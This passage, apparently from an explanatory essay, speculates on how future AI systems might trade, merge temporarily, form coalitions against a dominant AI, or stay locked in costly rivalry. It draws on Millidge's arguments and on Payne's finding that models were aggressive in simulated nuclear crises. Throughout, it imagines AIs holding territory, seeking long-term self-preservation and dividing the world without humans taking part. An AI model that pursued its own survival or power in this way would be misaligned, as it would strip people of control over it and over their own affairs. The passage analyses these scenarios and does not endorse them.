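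Greater ability would help both inspectors and cheats, and no experiment has shown which it would help more. A small game also cannot settle whether AIs would start fights, because similar models were far more aggressive in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

### Trade, a divided world and lasting rivalry

AIs that couldn't verify a successor might trade instead of merging. In the example of the iron and copper mines, swapping mines brought the same gain as merging, and each AI kept its own goals and defences. They could also sign a treaty limiting weapons. Compliance with a treaty is easier to check than an AI's goals, because inspectors can count chips and missiles.

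Millidge suggests that minds might also merge temporarily. Slime moulds spend part of their lives as separate cells, come together to reproduce, and then disperse again. Two AIs might likewise pool their systems for a project or against a common enemy. This would require less trust than a permanent merger, since each could take back its share afterwards.

A divided world could last if each AI could defend its own territory. Millidge argues that empires stopped growing largely because generals rebelled and officials kept the taxes. An AI could send copies of itself in their place, which would remove that limit on growth. But copies can change, and Millidge compares a copy that starts to pursue its own growth to a cancer. Distance makes this harder to prevent. A signal between California and Hangzhou takes about a twentieth of a second through a cable, so distance would be a minor problem for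 a merged AI on Earth. A message to the nearest stars and its reply would take more than eight years, and an AI that spread that far might split into several.

Rival AIs are also more likely to stay separate if there are more than two of them. Millidge notes that an AI can be stronger than any of its rivals and still be weaker than all of them together. The United States and China have eleven leading developers, so the weaker AIs could ally whenever one threatened to dominate. Such a coalition might be the first step towards a merger, or it might break up once the danger had passed, as the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Second World War.

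Lasting rivalry would waste resources, but the rivals could sustain it. In most years of the Cold War, the United States spent roughly 5 to 10% of its national income on its armed forces. If two AIs could hold each other off with a similar share of their resources, a merger would save them no more than about a tenth of what they have, and they could lose everything if it was flawed.

The better argument against rivalry is that the risk of war adds up. A 1% chance of war each year comes to a 63% chance of at least one war over a century. Human leaders rarely plan that far ahead, but an AI that expected to exist for thousands of years would have good reason to look for something more secure than a balance of power.

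People could lose out even if the AIs remained rivals. Thirty years before they went to war with each other, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885, in which no African state took part.
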